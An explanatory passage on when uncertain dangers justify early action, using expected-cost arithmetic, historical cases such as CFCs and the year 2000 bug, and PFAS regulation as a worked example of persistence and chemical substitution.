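Suppose early action costs $2 million. If a danger is 90 per cent likely but waiting would add only $1 million of damage, the expected cost of waiting is $900,000, so waiting is better. If another danger is only 5 per cent likely but waiting would add $100 million of damage, the expected cost is $5 million, so acting early is better. An unlikely danger can therefore justify early action when an almost certain one does not, because the decision also depends on how much damage waiting would add.

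The past cases include all four combinations:

| | Waiting would be costly if the danger were real | Waiting would be cheap even if the danger were real |
|---|---|---|
| Danger was real | CO₂ and CFCs, which stay in the air for decades or longer | the year 2000 bug in old programs that companies were about to replace |
| False alarm | lunar germs, which nobody could have recalled | meteoroids, since engineers could add shielding to the next spacecraft |

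Waiting tends to do more harm when a replacement takes many years, when many people already use the old system, or when something harmful accumulates. People can often estimate these factors while they are still arguing about the danger. For instance, engineers can calculate how long a satellite will stay in orbit at 1,000 km without knowing when the next collision will happen. Someone planning a switch to a new encryption method can likewise use the internet's slow adoption of IPv6 to estimate how long the switch might take.

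If the use of a system grows by 10 per cent a year, there is about twice as much of it to replace after seven years. But growth also means that a mistaken restriction would deprive more people of the product's benefits. Growth is a good reason to investigate early and to design new equipment that is easy to change, but a weaker reason for a ban.

People raise false alarms when they take signs that delay would be harmful as proof that a danger is real. Others take doubt about the danger as proof that waiting is safe and miss warnings, as happened with orbital debris in the 1970s.

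### PFAS as a worked example

It is still unresolved whether restricting PFAS as a family is premature, partly because scientists have barely studied many of these chemicals.

The evidence that a typical member of a drug class is dangerous is fairly weak. Harm from a close chemical relative is a reason for suspicion, and Venning found it convincing for phenoxypropazine. But Insani and colleagues found no clear sign that drugs were more likely to get a new warning because related drugs had the same side effect, so a regulator who called every member toxic would go beyond the evidence.

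The evidence that delay is harmful is much stronger, because so many PFAS hardly break down. Suppose factories release one tonne a year of a chemical, and half of what is in the environment breaks down each year. The total levels off at about 1.4 tonnes. If the chemical does not break down at all, the total reaches 10 tonnes after ten years and 30 after thirty, and stopping the releases does not remove any of it.

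Replacing one PFAS with another adds to the problem. If one member in five is harmful, and a manufacturer switches to a new member each time regulators restrict the last one, the chance that at least one of five successive replacements is harmful is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

The one-in-five figure is only an assumption, and the calculation treats the five chemicals as independent. But it shows how modest risks from each chemical can add up to a large one when regulators judge them one at a time.

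These signs justify measuring PFAS in water and blood and making manufacturers disclose the safety tests they have already done. They also justify limiting releases of the most persistent PFAS, and limiting uses that have a good PFAS-free substitute, as France has decided to do for cosmetics and most clothing. They don't justify immediately banning uses that have no good substitute, such as some medical devices, unless there is also evidence that the particular chemical does harm or that people cannot keep it out of the environment.

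Regulators could set triggers for the remaining uses. They might restrict a chemical once it was building up in people's blood and had harmed laboratory animals at comparable levels, and exempt one that broke down quickly into harmless substances. Manufacturers would then have a reason to test early, and nobody would have to wait for an illness to appear in a whole population, as happened with lead.
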